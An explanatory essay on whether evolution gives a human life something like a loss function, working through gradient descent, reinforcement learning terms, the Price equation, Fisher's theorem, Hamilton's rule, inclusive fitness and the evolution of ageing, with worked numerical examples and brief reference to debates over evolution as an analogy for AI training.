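# Does evolution give a human lifetime a loss function? Inclusive fitness, drives and the analogy with machine learning

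## Natural selection, lifetime learning and loss functions

Natural selection is the process by which heritable traits become more common in a population because their bearers leave more descendants. It shaped the human brain, which then goes on changing for decades as each person learns. People who train artificial neural networks describe their work in similar-sounding terms, as a procedure that adjusts a system step by step to reduce a number called the loss. The comparison raises the question of whether a human life maximises anything and, if it does, whether the maximising is done by the person, the brain or the long process that built the brain.

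Evolutionary biology, neuroscience and machine learning theory each supply part of an answer, but the parts do not obviously fit together. The question also matters to a dispute about artificial intelligence (AI), in which some writers draw conclusions about what training may do to machines from what evolution did to humans. Much of the confusion arises because some words have different meanings in different fields.

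### Three processes of change

An organism's genome is all the DNA it inherits. Members of a species carry slightly different versions of many stretches of this DNA, and each version is called a gene variant, or allele. The phenotype is the organism's body, chemistry and behaviour, which the genome and the environment produce together.

Natural selection changes populations. A variant becomes more or less common from one generation to the next because its carriers leave more or fewer descendants than other animals do, while each animal's genome stays roughly as it was at conception. Suppose a tenth of a population carries a variant, and carriers leave 1% more offspring than everyone else. Ignoring sex and new mutations, their share of the next generation is 0.101/(0.101 + 0.9), or about 10.09%. The variant needs some 440 generations to get from a tenth of the population to nine tenths. For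 humans, at 25 years a generation, that is about 11,000 years for a single variant. For a whole adaptation such as bird migration, the evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr (1961), in *Cause and Effect in Biology*, wrote of "many thousands of generations". He also stressed that mutation, which supplies the variants, occurs regardless of what the organism needs.

Learning changes a single brain in response to experiences such as a burn, a good meal or a repeated word, mostly by altering the strengths of the connections between nerve cells. It can take a second or half a lifetime. The genome still strongly affects what an animal can learn and when, as two of Mayr's examples show. A young cowbird grows up in the nest of another species and never sees another cowbird, yet it seeks out cowbirds once it is independent, because it inherits the ability to recognize them. A gosling instead inherits a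 readiness to learn what its parent looks like, and will accept as its parent the first moving object it can follow after hatching.

Death erases what a brain has learned, except for what culture passes on. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope estimates that the people of one generation together take many billions of learning steps before differential reproduction makes one small genetic change. The figure depends on what counts as a step, but learning takes more steps than selection under any sensible definition.

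The third case is an artificial neural network, a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, a program measures how badly the network does on some examples, works out which way to adjust each parameter to do better, adjusts them all slightly, and repeats. A large training run takes weeks or months. Developers often then fix the parameters and use the network without further training, whereas a living brain keeps learning.

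Selection and learning are also nested, since selection shaped the brain that does the learning. Gwern's *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* describes such arrangements as a slow "outer" loss (such as death or reproductive failure) that trains and constrains a fast "inner" loss. This picture is useful, but "loss" is a metaphor here, because nobody wrote down a function for the outer level and nothing in nature computes one.

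### Loss, gradient, reward and policy

In the strict sense, a loss function assigns a number to each setting of a system's parameters. Paul (2017), in *Optimization and Gradient Descent*, a set of university lecture slides, defines it as the training error at parameters *w* and writes it *L(w)*. "Objective" is a broader term that covers any quantity a procedure raises or lowers. Maximising a quantity is the same as minimising its negative, so it makes no important difference which of the two people speak of.

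One parameter is enough to show how training works. Suppose a model predicts a taxi fare by multiplying the distance in kilometres by *w*, and the only training example is a 2 km trip that cost 6 euros. With squared error as the loss,

$L(w) = (2w - 6)^2$.

Start at *w* = 1. The model predicts 2 euros, and the loss is 16. The gradient, which in one dimension is just the slope of the loss, is $4(2w - 6) = -16$. The minus sign means that a slightly larger *w* would give a smaller loss. Gradient descent therefore moves *w* against the slope, by an amount that depends on a constant called the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.05,

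$w_{\text{new}} = 1 - 0.05 \times (-16) = 1.8$.

The model now predicts 3.60 euros and the loss is 5.76. Another step takes *w* to 2.28 and the loss to about 2.07, and further steps bring *w* closer to 3, where the loss and its slope are both zero. Training a large network works the same way, but each step adjusts billions of parameters at once.

The finished model multiplies a distance by *w* and does not use the loss. The squared error is part of the training program, and deleting that program would not change the model's predictions.

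Natural selection can take the same mathematical form, at least on paper. Grimmer, in *Evolutionary Meta-Learning in Neural Networks as a Neutral Testing Ground*, follows a lineage of asexual organisms whose genotype is a list of continuous numbers. Mutation scatters the offspring evenly in all directions, and the variation within the lineage stays small. The average genotype φ then moves from generation *g* to the next by

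$\phi_{g+1} = \phi_g + \sigma_g^2 \, \nabla \log F(\phi_g) + \text{noise}$.

Here *F* is fitness (for now, the expected number of offspring), and the equation describes gradient ascent on its logarithm. The population's variance σ² plays the role that the learning rate played in the taxi example, so a population without variation does not move, however steep the slope.

It is unclear how far this carries over to humans, since they reproduce sexually and inherit discrete variants. The slope also shifts, because each generation meets a somewhat different environment. Grimmer allows for that by letting *F* vary between generations. The essay *Evolution suggests robust rather than fragile generalization of alignment properties* treats this shift as a serious disanalogy, because selection criteria keep changing in evolution, while an engineer who trains an image classifier holds them constant.

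The taxi example also had a correct answer to compare with. Often there are only better and worse results of acting, and reinforcement learning deals with these cases. Sutton and Barto (2018) set out its main parts in *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook. A policy is the rule an agent uses to pick an action in each situation. Reward is a number that measures how desirable a state or action is in the short term, and a value function estimates how desirable a state is in the long term. The reward function is the rule that determines how much reward each situation produces.

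*Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence) illustrates the parts of a reinforcement learning system with a program that plays the arcade game Pac-Man. The policy takes in the pixels on the screen and puts out moves. A separate learning algorithm edits the policy so that it plays better. The reward function might give 10 points for a dot and take away 500 when a ghost catches the player. It assigns numbers to events in the game, whereas a loss function assigns them to settings of the parameters. A reward of minus 500 also doesn't show which earlier move was the mistake, and working that out is much of what makes reinforcement learning hard.

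In an animal, the counterpart is a reward signal in the brain, which strengthens or weakens the behaviour and thoughts that came before it. Researchers have to infer the animal's reward function because there is no programmer who could show it to them.

### Three meanings of "optimises"

The claim that X optimises F can mean three different things. In the tendency sense, changes in X tend to raise F. In the history sense, X exists because its forerunners scored well on F. In the planning sense, X contains a representation of F and chooses what to do by working out what would raise F. People switch between these senses without noticing, and some arguments depend on the switch.

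Suppose a student builds a thermostat from a metal strip and a switch, and let F be how close the room's temperature is to 20 degrees. The strip bends when it is warm, so the switch opens when the room warms and closes when it cools, and these changes tend to raise F. But the thermostat has no predecessors that scored well or badly on anything, and it does not plan.

A heart is nearly the reverse case, if F is the number of descendants that its owner and the owner's relatives leave. Hearts exist because animals with working circulation left more young, so the history sense applies in full. Now consider the heart of a man of eighty who has no living relatives. It speeds up on the stairs and slows down in sleep, exactly as it always did, and none of these adjustments will add a descendant to anyone. (With blood flow to the muscles as F, the same heart does satisfy the tendency sense. A claim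 that something optimises is incomplete until the F is on the table.)

A beginner at chess is planning when she aims for checkmate, imagines positions two moves ahead and picks the move that looks best. If F is her chance of winning, she may plan so badly that most of her moves lower F. Her existence also doesn't depend on her ancestors having won at chess.

The same test applies to some claims about evolution. Mayr held that an individual can act purposefully because its DNA carries a program for doing so, but that a historical process such as natural selection cannot. A population under selection may therefore satisfy the tendency sense with respect to fitness, even though selection involves no planning.

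The essay *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* describes a thought experiment in which someone offers to kill you now and rebuild your atoms into an entity that works as hard as possible for the inclusive fitness of your genes (roughly, your own reproduction plus your effect on your relatives' reproduction). If you decline, you are not planning for fitness above all else. Your refusal is still compatible with the history sense, since your brain may be exactly the kind that selection for fitness produced.

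### Ultimate and proximate explanation

Biologists had to separate evolutionary history from mechanism long before anyone compared brains with trained networks. Mayr asked why a warbler at his summer place in New Hampshire started south on the night of 25 August, and listed four causes. The bird eats insects and would starve there in winter. Its species has evolved a genetic constitution that makes it respond to certain cues. The days had grown short enough to make it ready to migrate. A cold air mass came through that day. Mayr called the last two causes proximate because they concern the bird's physiology and immediate surroundings. The first two are ultimate causes, which have a history of selection behind them.

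Proximate and ultimate explanations don't compete, though people have argued as if they did. Mayr quoted a physiologist, Jacques Loeb, who reported that earlier writers had explained the growth of a tadpole's legs as an adaptation to life on land. Loeb meant to correct them by pointing out that feeding thyroid gland to a very young tadpole makes its legs grow at once. Both explanations can be true, because one concerns what triggers the growth and the other why frogs have a growth program with such a trigger. Similarly, a child eats honey because it tastes sweet, and honey tastes sweet to children because ancestors with a taste for sugar did better. Hunger, pleasure and everything a person learns are part of the proximate explanation, while fitness is part of the ultimate one.

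In 1963 the ethologist Niko Tinbergen set out four questions about behaviour: what causes it, what its survival value is, how it evolved and how it develops in the individual (its ontogeny). Verhulst and Bolhuis (2010) trace the first three to Huxley in 1914; Tinbergen added the fourth, which covers lifetime learning.

Some biologists think that Mayr distinguished proximate from ultimate causes too sharply. Laland, Sterelny and colleagues (2011), in *Cause and Effect in Biology Revisited*, accept the distinction for bird migration, where the seasons stay the same whatever birds do. It is harder to apply to the peacock's tail, which evolved because peahens preferred it. A peahen's preference is partly a product of her own experience, so a proximate mechanism in one animal is a source of selection on another. Human culture gives them an even stronger case, because what people learned within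 their lifetimes changed what selection favoured afterwards. People learned to plant crops and keep animals, and the new diet then selected for gene variants that help to digest starch.

This is a good objection to treating selection and learning as completely separate processes, but a much weaker objection to distinguishing between the two questions. *Ernst Mayr's 'ultimate/proximate' distinction reconsidered and reconstructed* (2003) finds false statements in Mayr's essay but still defends a version of the distinction, as one between dynamical and statistical explanation.

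### Candidates for the objective of a life

If a human life has an objective, evolutionary biology's candidate is inclusive fitness. It belongs to ultimate explanation, and a person could live a whole life without hearing of it.

The idea of total reward comes from reinforcement learning. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* states a "reward hypothesis" that one can think of all goals and purposes as maximising the expected sum of a single number received over time. For a person, this would be the sum of the brain's own reward signals from birth to death.

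A third candidate, from neuroscience, is prediction error: the mismatch between what a brain expects and what it then gets. On this view a brain changes so as to make the mismatch smaller. (Reward prediction error is narrower, since it concerns only expectations about reward.)

The last candidate is that there is no such objective, which is an ordinary possibility in the mathematics. Grimmer points out that a learning algorithm fully specifies a learning process, whether or not anyone can name a function that it optimises. For some update rules, no such function exists. For example, a rule might move a system's two parameters a little way round a circle at each step. After one lap the parameters are back where they began, so any fixed function of them has its original value again and cannot have risen at every step.

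## What natural selection increases

We can't assume that natural selection always increases some quantity, because a process that returns a system to its starting state doesn't. Fitness is the usual candidate, but "selection maximises fitness" could refer to the average fitness of a population, the number of animals in it, the share of one gene variant or the design of each animal, and these can move in opposite directions. This section therefore begins with an equation that describes what selection does to any trait, without assuming that anything improves.

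### The Price equation

George Price, a chemist and science journalist who took up evolutionary theory in London, published the equation in 1970. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, writes it in a form equivalent to

$\Delta \bar{z} = \mathrm{Cov}(w, z) + \mathrm{E}(w \, \Delta z)$.

Here *z* is any measurable trait of a parent, and $\bar{z}$ is its average over the population. The parent's relative fitness *w* is its number of offspring divided by the population average, so *w* averages 1. Δ*z* is the difference between the parent's trait and the average trait of its offspring. Cov is covariance, which is positive when parents with more of the trait tend to have more offspring, and E is the average over all parents.

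In a hypothetical example, four asexual plants have 2, 4, 6 and 8 thorns. They leave 1, 1, 2 and 4 offspring, so their relative fitnesses are 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 2. Each offspring has as many thorns as its parent, except that the eight-thorned plant's offspring have seven.

The covariance is the average of *wz* minus the average of *z*, or 6.25 − 5 = 1.25. This selection term is how much the average number of thorns would rise if every plant bred true. The transmission term, E(*w*Δ*z*), is 2 × (−1)/4 = −0.5. The two terms add up to a rise of 0.75, which agrees with the offspring's average of 46/8 = 5.75 thorns, up from 5.

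The selection term also equals the slope of the best-fit line for fitness against thorns, here 0.25, multiplied by the variance in thorns, here 5. If all four plants had the same number of thorns, the variance would be zero and so would the selection term, however useful an extra thorn might be.

The equation doesn't predict anything, because using it requires already knowing the offspring counts. Van Veelen and colleagues compared it to a footballer explaining that his team will win by scoring more goals than the other side. Gardner replies that a child learning the game needs to hear exactly that. This seems fair, since the equation gives a completely general definition of selection. But *z* can be thorns, height or anything else, and the equation doesn't single out a function that the population climbs.

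### Fisher's theorem and a falling average

To get such a function, one can put fitness itself in the place of the trait. The geneticist Ronald Fisher stated the result in 1930, long before Price, and called it the fundamental theorem of natural selection: fitness increases at a rate equal to the genetic variance in fitness. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) derives a simple version from the Price equation. Let *W* be the number of offspring that a type of organism leaves, and assume that the offspring inherit it exactly. The transmission term vanishes, and

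$\Delta \bar{W} = \mathrm{Var}(W) / \bar{W}$.

The four plants left 1, 1, 2 and 4 offspring, with an average of 2 and a variance of 1.5. If each type keeps its fitness, the average should rise by 1.5/2 = 0.75 in the next generation, and it does: (1 + 1 + 2×2 + 4×4)/8 = 2.75. A variance is never negative, so the average rises until only the fittest type remains. This result, more than any other, makes selection look like a procedure with an objective.

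The same derivation shows that the guarantee holds only when mutation rates are very low. The guarantee also requires each type's fitness to stay the same as the population changes, which it often doesn't.

*Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness* (Wild and West, 2026) analyses a game in which animals interact in pairs and each may help the other to its own disadvantage. In an example with made-up numbers, two animals that don't help leave 4 young each. Helping reduces the helper's young by 1 and increases its partner's by 3, so two helpers leave 6 each. If only one helps, it leaves 3 and its partner leaves 7. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because an animal leaves one more young by not helping, whatever its partner does, yet two non-helpers do worse than two helpers.

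Suppose that pairs form at random, that young behave like their parent and that 90% of the animals help. Helpers then average 5.7 young, non-helpers 6.7, and the whole population 5.8. In the next generation the helpers' share is about 88.4% and the average is about 5.77. Selection favours non-helpers in every generation, and the average falls towards 4.

Fisher's theorem concerns only part of the change in average fitness, so it can hold even when average fitness falls. Biologists puzzled for decades over apparent failures like this one, as Frank recounts in *Universal expressions of population change by the Price equation* (2015), until Price worked out that Fisher had divided the total change into two parts. In the game, if non-helpers replaced some helpers while every animal still received as much help as before, average fitness would rise by 0.016, which is the variance in fitness (0.09)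 divided by 5.8. The theorem describes this part of the change. But there is now less help to go round, which lowers every animal's fitness by 0.047, so the net change is −0.031. Frank's *The Price Equation Program* likewise equates the genetic variance with the partial change that selection causes and inheritance passes on.

Kaj Sotala's essay *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* (also titled *Evolution suggests robust rather than fragile generalization of alignment properties*) takes a less artificial example from a textbook. A fruiting bush evolves a trunk, shades its neighbours and gets their water. Trees spread until there are no bushes left. The trees then shade one another and put into wood the resources that the bushes put into fruit, so the average plant leaves fewer offspring than before.

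### Share and number

Another possible objective is the number of gene copies. The essay *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* proposes roughly this. A commenter, TekhneMakre, replied with an imaginary species that has two genes. Gene A makes its carriers reproduce slightly more than non-carriers, but each copy makes every member of the species reproduce slightly less. Gene B makes its carriers reproduce slightly less than non-carriers, but each copy makes every member reproduce slightly more. B disappears, while A spreads until every animal has it, even if the species then dies out.

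Non-helping in the prisoner's dilemma behaves like A, and helping behaves like B. A variant spreads when its share of the gene pool grows, whether the total rises or falls. TekhneMakre allowed that growing in share and growing in number coincide more closely while a species still has room to expand, but only until the species fills that room.

The essay's author objected that a gene which cut a population from a million to ten, while reaching a share of 100%, would get a perfect score on this measure. It would, which is a good reason not to call a high share a success, but no reason to think the gene wouldn't spread. The author's better point is that groups and species also compete, so a population ruined by such a gene may give way to one without it. TekhneMakre thought that nearly all selection is between variants within one gene pool. Gardner shows how to split the Price equation's selection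 term into a part between groups and a part within them, and finds no general reason for either to dominate, so the mathematics doesn't settle the question.

### A cycle in bacteria

Selection does not always raise average fitness or population size. An example in Sotala's essay, also from a textbook, shows that in at least some populations there is no other quantity that selection always raises either.

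Some bacteria make a toxin that kills their competitors and an antidote that protects them from it. Suppose making the antidote slows a bacterium's growth by 4% and making the toxin slows it by another 4%. Bacteria that make neither grow fastest when left alone, but toxin-makers kill them and take over. Every bacterium is then immune, so the toxin kills nothing and a strain that makes only the antidote outgrows the rest. Once the toxin has gone, the antidote is useless too, and a strain that makes neither spreads. The population is then back where it started, and a new toxin-maker can invade.

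With these costs, the growth rate of the whole population goes from 100 to 92, then to 96, then back to 100. The rate falls on one stage of the cycle and rises on the others. No other function of the population's make-up can rise all the way round either, just as none could for the rule that moves in a circle. (This holds only if the population returns to an earlier state. One that spirals in towards a stable mixture might have such a function, and which of the two happens depends on the details.)

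Each strain that spreads is fitter than the one it replaces, but these advantages don't add up to an overall increase in the population's fitness.

### Hamilton's rule and inclusive fitness

Average fitness can fall even when each animal does the best it can. In the prisoner's dilemma, an animal leaves more young by refusing to help than by helping, whatever its partner does. So perhaps selection improves the individual. To state this precisely, biologists need a way to measure the fitness of an animal whose behaviour also affects its relatives. William Hamilton supplied one in 1964.

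Hamilton's rule states that selection favours a trait if

$rb > c$,

where *c* is the number of offspring the trait costs its bearer, *b* is the number it adds for the recipient, and *r* is their relatedness. For full siblings *r* is ½, for half-siblings ¼, for cousins ⅛ and for clones 1. If an animal carries a rare variant, the chance that a full sibling carries it too is about ½. More generally, as Gardner explains, *r* is a regression slope that measures how well one animal's genes predict its partner's. It can be negative, when the partner is less similar than a random member of the population, and this possibility led to a theory of spite. The rule follows from the Price equation: the slope of fitness on a social trait splits into −*c*, the effect of an animal's own trait, and *rb*, the effect of its partner's.

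Suppose a bird with a rare variant gives up 2 young of her own so that her sister can raise 5 more. The variant spreads because ½ × 5 = 2.5, which is more than 2. If the help produced only 3 extra young, the variant would decline, because ½ × 3 = 1.5, which is less than 2.

Inclusive fitness turns this into a score for an individual. Hamilton started with the adult offspring that an animal actually produces. He took away whatever part came from the help or harm of its social surroundings, and then added the animal's own effects on the offspring of its neighbours, each multiplied by relatedness. Wild and West express it as

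$W_{IF} = \bar{w} + (\beta_0 + r\beta_1)\,\Delta z$.

In this formula, $\bar{w}$ is the population's average reproductive success and Δ*z* is how far the animal's behaviour differs from the average. β₀ is the effect of this difference on the animal's own success, and β₁ is its effect on a partner's. For a costly act of help, β₀ is −*c* and β₁ is *b*.

The subtraction prevents the same offspring from being counted twice. Suppose the bird whose help adds only 3 young has a sister who would help her in the same way if she had the variant. The bird loses 2 young by helping. The sister has a ½ chance of carrying the variant, so the bird also receives, on average, help worth 1.5 young. Her own brood is therefore smaller by 0.5 than that of a bird without the variant, and the variant declines. Calculating her inclusive fitness leads to the same result. We leave out the 1.5 she receives and add half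 of the 3 she gives, which again gives −0.5. Someone who counts both the help received and the help given gets 1.5 − 2 + 1.5 = +1, and wrongly concludes that the variant will spread. In general, this mistake replaces ½*b* > *c* with *b* > *c*. Wild and West find it in a definition in E. O. Wilson's *Sociobiology* (1975).

Subtracting too much is also a mistake. Fromhage and Jennions, two biologists who want to replace inclusive fitness, imagined a species that breeds only in pairs, in which one partner produces two offspring and the other helps. If everything that depends on help is subtracted, the breeder scores 0 and the helper scores 2*r*, so every animal should prefer to help. Wild and West reply that Hamilton's subtraction covers only departures from the average social environment, so help that every breeder gets still counts. Switching from breeding to helping then changes an animal's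 score by −2 + 2*r*, which is negative unless the partners are clones.

Helping can spread in the prisoner's dilemma if the partners are relatives. With *b* = 3 and *c* = 1, it spreads when their relatedness, *r*, is above ⅓. But relatives who stay near home also compete for the same places, and in Wild and West's simulations of a similar game, less mixing made cooperation harder.

### Organisms as maximisers

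Alan Grafen, a theoretical biologist, developed Hamilton's idea into a formal claim about design. He proved links between the Price equation and an optimisation problem in which each animal picks the available option with the highest inclusive fitness. Roughly, every animal does the best it can if and only if selection changes nothing and no available variant could spread. Grafen concluded that selection leads organisms to look as if they were designed to maximise inclusive fitness.

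Because of the "as if", the claim doesn't require any animal to know or want anything. Wild and West give two conditions that a quantity must meet for organisms to look designed to maximise it: the organism must control the quantity, and selection must favour genes that raise it. An animal's number of offspring doesn't meet the first condition, because it includes the results of other animals' help. Inclusive fitness does, because it leaves those results out. The falling average in the prisoner's dilemma doesn't refute the claim, which is about individual animals. Each non-helper does the best it can with the partner it has, even though the population's average falls.

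In *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), the philosopher Samir Okasha asks when it makes sense to treat an organism as an agent with a goal. His main condition is unity of purpose, which means that the organism's evolved traits must contribute to one overall goal and not work against each other. He is more sceptical of treating natural selection itself as an agent, a sort of Mother Nature who chooses between designs.

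Some genes violate unity of purpose. An animal with two different variants of a gene normally passes each to half of its eggs or sperm. In meiotic drive, one variant gets into more than half, for instance by disabling the sperm that lack it. Suppose that a rare driving variant gets into 90% of a carrier's eggs or sperm, and that carriers leave 20% fewer offspring than other animals. In a stable population, where each animal leaves two offspring on average, a variant with no effect leaves an average of 2 × 0.5 = 1 copy of itself. The driving variant leaves 2 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.44, so it spreads quickly even though it harms every animal that carries it.

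The Price equation covers this case. Let *z* be the driver's share of an animal's two gene copies, which is 0.5 for a carrier. While the driver is rare, each carrier adds −0.2 × 0.5 = −0.10 to the selection sum and 0.8 × 0.4 = +0.32 to the transmission sum. Selection between animals opposes the driver, but biased transmission more than makes up for it. Variants elsewhere in the genome do better if they suppress the driver, so "the organism's goal" no longer describes all the genes in a single body. Most genes can't bias their own transmission and gain only when the whole animal or its relatives reproduce, so the description still works for most purposes.

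### The dispute over inclusive fitness

In 2010 Martin Nowak, Corina Tarnita and E. O. Wilson argued in *Nature* that inclusive fitness contributes little to explaining social behaviour, even that of sterile worker ants and bees, its standard example. According to Woodford (2019), in *Evaluating inclusive fitness*, the article was especially polarising because Wilson had once been a leading advocate of the theory. Abbot and colleagues (2011) published a reply with 137 signatures, a number that indicates how biologists felt but doesn't settle a mathematical question. Nowak and Allen (2015), in *Inclusive Fitness Theorizing Invokes Phenomena That Are Not Relevant for the Evolution of Eusociality*, still held that attempts to rebut the 2010 article relied on "dubious mathematics". Queller, Rong and Liao (2015), in *Some Agreement on Kin Selection and Eusociality?*, answered that the 2010 model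 neither refuted kin selection nor added any insight into insect societies.

Allen, Nowak and Wilson extended the criticism in 2013. In *The inclusive fitness controversy*, Birch (2017) identifies what they got right by distinguishing Hamilton's rule from inclusive fitness.

In its most general form, Hamilton's rule defines *b*, *c* and *r* as regression coefficients, which makes it always true. But anyone with enough data to calculate the three numbers could work out the evolutionary change directly. Birch compares the rule to the statement that a candidate wins a US presidential election if and only if the candidate gets more than 269 electoral votes. The coefficients also need not reflect causes. The critics describe a "hanger-on" trait that makes an animal seek the company of others with high fitness. The trait benefits nobody, yet the regression gives a positive *b*.

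Birch grants all this but still uses the rule to classify explanations. If a trait reduces its bearer's own lifetime reproduction and spreads anyway, either relatives benefit or something other than selection between organisms is responsible, such as meiotic drive. Even the hanger-on case fits, because *rb* equals *c* there, which correctly implies that selection does not favor the trait.

A more serious problem with inclusive fitness itself is that it assigns each bit of reproductive success to the one animal that caused it, which works only if the effects add up. If two animals can catch prey together and neither can catch any alone, there is no fact about which of them produced the extra young. Levin and Grafen, who defend the concept, accept in *Inclusive fitness is an indispensable approximation for understanding organismal design* that it is undefined to the extent that effects are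 strictly non-additive. Birch responds by appealing to weak selection, where each new variant makes only a small difference and the effects nearly add up. Hamilton had separate reasons for thinking that complex adaptations accumulate through such small differences.

Inclusive fitness seems to be a good approximation to what eyes and parental care look designed for, but the critics are right that selection doesn't exactly maximise it in every population.

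### Measure or target

Sotala draws the stronger conclusion from the hard cases that selection is really for the trait, and fitness only measures how strongly selection acts on it. Sotala imagines, for example, breeding peppered moths to be paler. Of 100 moths, 36 have two copies of a "light" variant, 48 have one and 16 have none. The breeder lets all 36 pale moths breed, along with 36 of the intermediate ones and 8 of the dark ones. If each contributes 100 eggs or sperm, the light variant goes from 120 copies to 5,400 and the dark one from 80 to 2,600. Their fitnesses are therefore 45 and 32.5, and the light variant's share rises from 60% to 67.5%.

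The breeder wanted pale moths, and the two numbers measure how much the procedure favoured them, so it would be strange to say that the breeder was optimising for fitness. Sotala adds that the equations stay the same when birds do the choosing. In England, factory soot made dark moths harder for birds to see, and dark moths became common. When the air cleared, pale ones came back. On this view, selection was first for darkness and later for paleness, with no single target throughout.

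The best reply, from a commenter under the essay, is that a breeder could choose a colour at random and fitness would follow from that choice, but nobody chooses the colour of wild moths. Soot changed which moths got eaten, and that changed the colour of the population. We can predict what will happen when the air clears if we know that the moths that survive and breed best become more common, but not if we know only that selection favoured dark moths in sooty cities.

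Sotala also says that whatever gets selected has the highest fitness by definition. This is true if fitness means the number of offspring counted afterwards. Gardner recommends using the expected number where chance matters, and under that definition a variant with lower fitness can spread by luck. Part of the disagreement is also about words, since Gardner calls fitness the "target of selection" and the trait the "character under selection", which is nearly the reverse of Sotala's usage.

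The reply is right about causes, since survival and reproduction, not colour, explain why the favoured colour changed. But Sotala is right that fitness differs from a loss function in the strict sense, which always gives the same parameter settings the same value. A dark moth's fitness is high in a sooty wood and low in a clean one, and a toxin-maker's fitness depends on how many of its neighbours are immune. Adding the environment and the rest of the population to the inputs would restore a fixed function. Selection would still not steadily increase its value, because those inputs also change, partly because of selection itself.

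### Traits and molecules

Fitness concerns genes as units of inheritance, which Gregor Mendel inferred from his peas without knowing any of the chemistry. "Gene" can also mean a stretch of DNA, and confusing the two meanings sometimes leads people to misunderstand the objective of evolution as making as many copies as possible of certain DNA molecules.

A trait succeeds under natural selection if later organisms inherit it, regardless of how many DNA molecules each body contains. Making DNA takes few resources, but a variant that put two spare genomes into every cell of the body, tripling the number of molecules, would spread no faster than its rivals unless its carriers also had more descendants. Human red blood cells discard their nucleus, with its DNA, as they mature. A tumour can copy its host's genome billions of times while the host's fitness falls. Transposons, stretches of DNA that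 insert extra copies of themselves elsewhere in the genome, come closest to an exception, but their extra copies outlast the animal only if they get into eggs or sperm.

For nearly all of the history of life, organisms that passed on traits through reproduction also passed on DNA or a close chemical relative. A commenter on *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* noted that the evolutionary record therefore fits "copies of DNA" and "copies of anything that does the same job" equally well as descriptions of what selection increases. The Price equation would apply unchanged if future descendants inherited their traits through a different chemistry, since it requires only parents, offspring and a measurable trait.

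## Scoring a single life by its contribution to fitness

The Price equation scores a parent's life by its number of offspring relative to the average. This score leaves out when the offspring were born, which matters in a growing or shrinking population, and what the parent did for its relatives. Life-history theory, which studies how survival and reproduction vary with age, provides a better score. Whether anything inside the animal responds to that score is a separate question.

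### Survival, births and growth

The score needs two schedules. Survival, *l*(*x*), is the share of newborns still alive at age *x*. Fertility, *m*(*x*), is the average number of offspring that an animal of age *x* has. (The example below counts only daughters, so that one female replaces another.) If both schedules stay fixed, the population eventually grows at a steady rate *r*, which the Euler-Lotka equation determines:

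$\sum_x e^{-rx}\, l(x)\, m(x) = 1$.

*Physiological dynamics, reproduction‐maintenance allocations, and life history evolution* uses *r* as the measure of fitness, on the grounds that such a measure should show whether a strategy will spread.

If an imaginary bird population grows by 25% a year, a daughter born a year later makes up a smaller share of it, so each year of delay multiplies her weight by 1/1.25 = 0.8.

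| Age *x* | Alive, *l*(*x*) | Daughters, *m*(*x*) | Weight, *e*^(−*rx*) | Contribution at this age | Contribution from this age on | Reproductive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.8 | 0.60 | 1 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 2 | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.40 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 1.25 | 0.512 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.41 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each contribution is the product of the three numbers before it, and the contributions add up to 1, as the equation requires.

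The same weights can be used to score an actual life. A female that has two daughters at age 1 scores 2 × 0.8 = 1.6, while one that has two at age 3 scores about 1.02. In a shrinking population, the later daughters would count for more. Luck strongly affects any one bird's score, so whether a gene variant spreads depends on the average score of many carriers.

The last column shows a quantity that Ronald Fisher introduced, reproductive value. It measures how much an animal that has already reached a given age will contribute, on average, to the ancestry of future generations:

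$v(x) = \dfrac{e^{rx}}{l(x)} \sum_{y \ge x} e^{-ry}\, l(y)\, m(y)$.

These values are easiest to calculate backwards. A three-year-old has 1.25 daughters to come. A two-year-old has 2 daughters now and an even chance of reaching age 3, so her value is 2 + 0.5 × 0.8 × 1.25 = 2.5. A newborn's value is only 1, because half of all newborns die before they can breed. Value functions in reinforcement learning have the same form, since they add the reward for the present step to a discounted value for the next.

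### Why selection weakens with age

Two years after his papers on inclusive fitness, Hamilton calculated how much a small change in mortality at one age affects fitness, in *The moulding of senescence by natural selection* (1966). He found that the same change matters at least as much at an earlier age as at a later one. In the table, the effect is proportional to the contribution from that age on. A mutation that kills a tenth of its carriers just before their first breeding season reduces the sum of contributions by 0.1. If it kills them just before the third season, the reduction is 0.008, and if it kills them after the last season, there is no reduction.

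Reproductive value is a poor guide to how strongly selection acts against death at each age. It is 2.5 at both age 1 and age 2, but selection against death is two and a half times as strong at age 1, because twice as many birds reach that age and the population has grown less by then. Peter Medawar, who wrote about ageing before Hamilton, made the same point with test tubes that break at random and that an experimenter replaces. *Medawar and Hamilton on the selective forces in the evolution of ageing* (Giaimo, 2021) reconstructs his argument as follows. An old tube is as good as a new one and has the same reproductive value, but older groups contain fewer tubes, so a defect that appears late affects less of the future population. Selection therefore weakens with age even in a population that hasn't yet evolved ageing.

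Harmful mutations with late effects can accumulate for this reason. A variant can also spread by increasing early births, even if it shortens life. Suppose a variant raises the bird's fertility at age 1 from 1.5 daughters to 1.8, but kills every carrier just before her third breeding season. A newborn carrier can expect 1.40 daughters in her life, slightly fewer than the 1.41 other birds can expect. But her weighted contributions add up to 0.72 + 0.32 = 1.04. Because this is more than 1, the number of carriers grows by more than 25% a year (about 29%), and the variant spreads.

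Hamilton concluded that ageing is inevitable for any conceivable organism, which seems too strong. Baudisch (2005), in *Hamilton's indicators of the force of selection*, showed that other ways of describing a mutation's effect give measures of selection that can rise with age. Bahry (2022), in *Senescence, trait parameterization and (st)age-specific forces of selection*, traces one such difference to Hamilton's assumption that genes multiply the chance of survival. If genes add to it instead, a gene that saves ten more animals per hundred makes little difference at an age when 90% survive anyway, but doubles the number of survivors at an age when only 10% do. Hamilton also admitted that his simple theory couldn't explain why infant mortality is especially high. In the table, a death at birth and a death just before the first breeding season reduce fitness equally.

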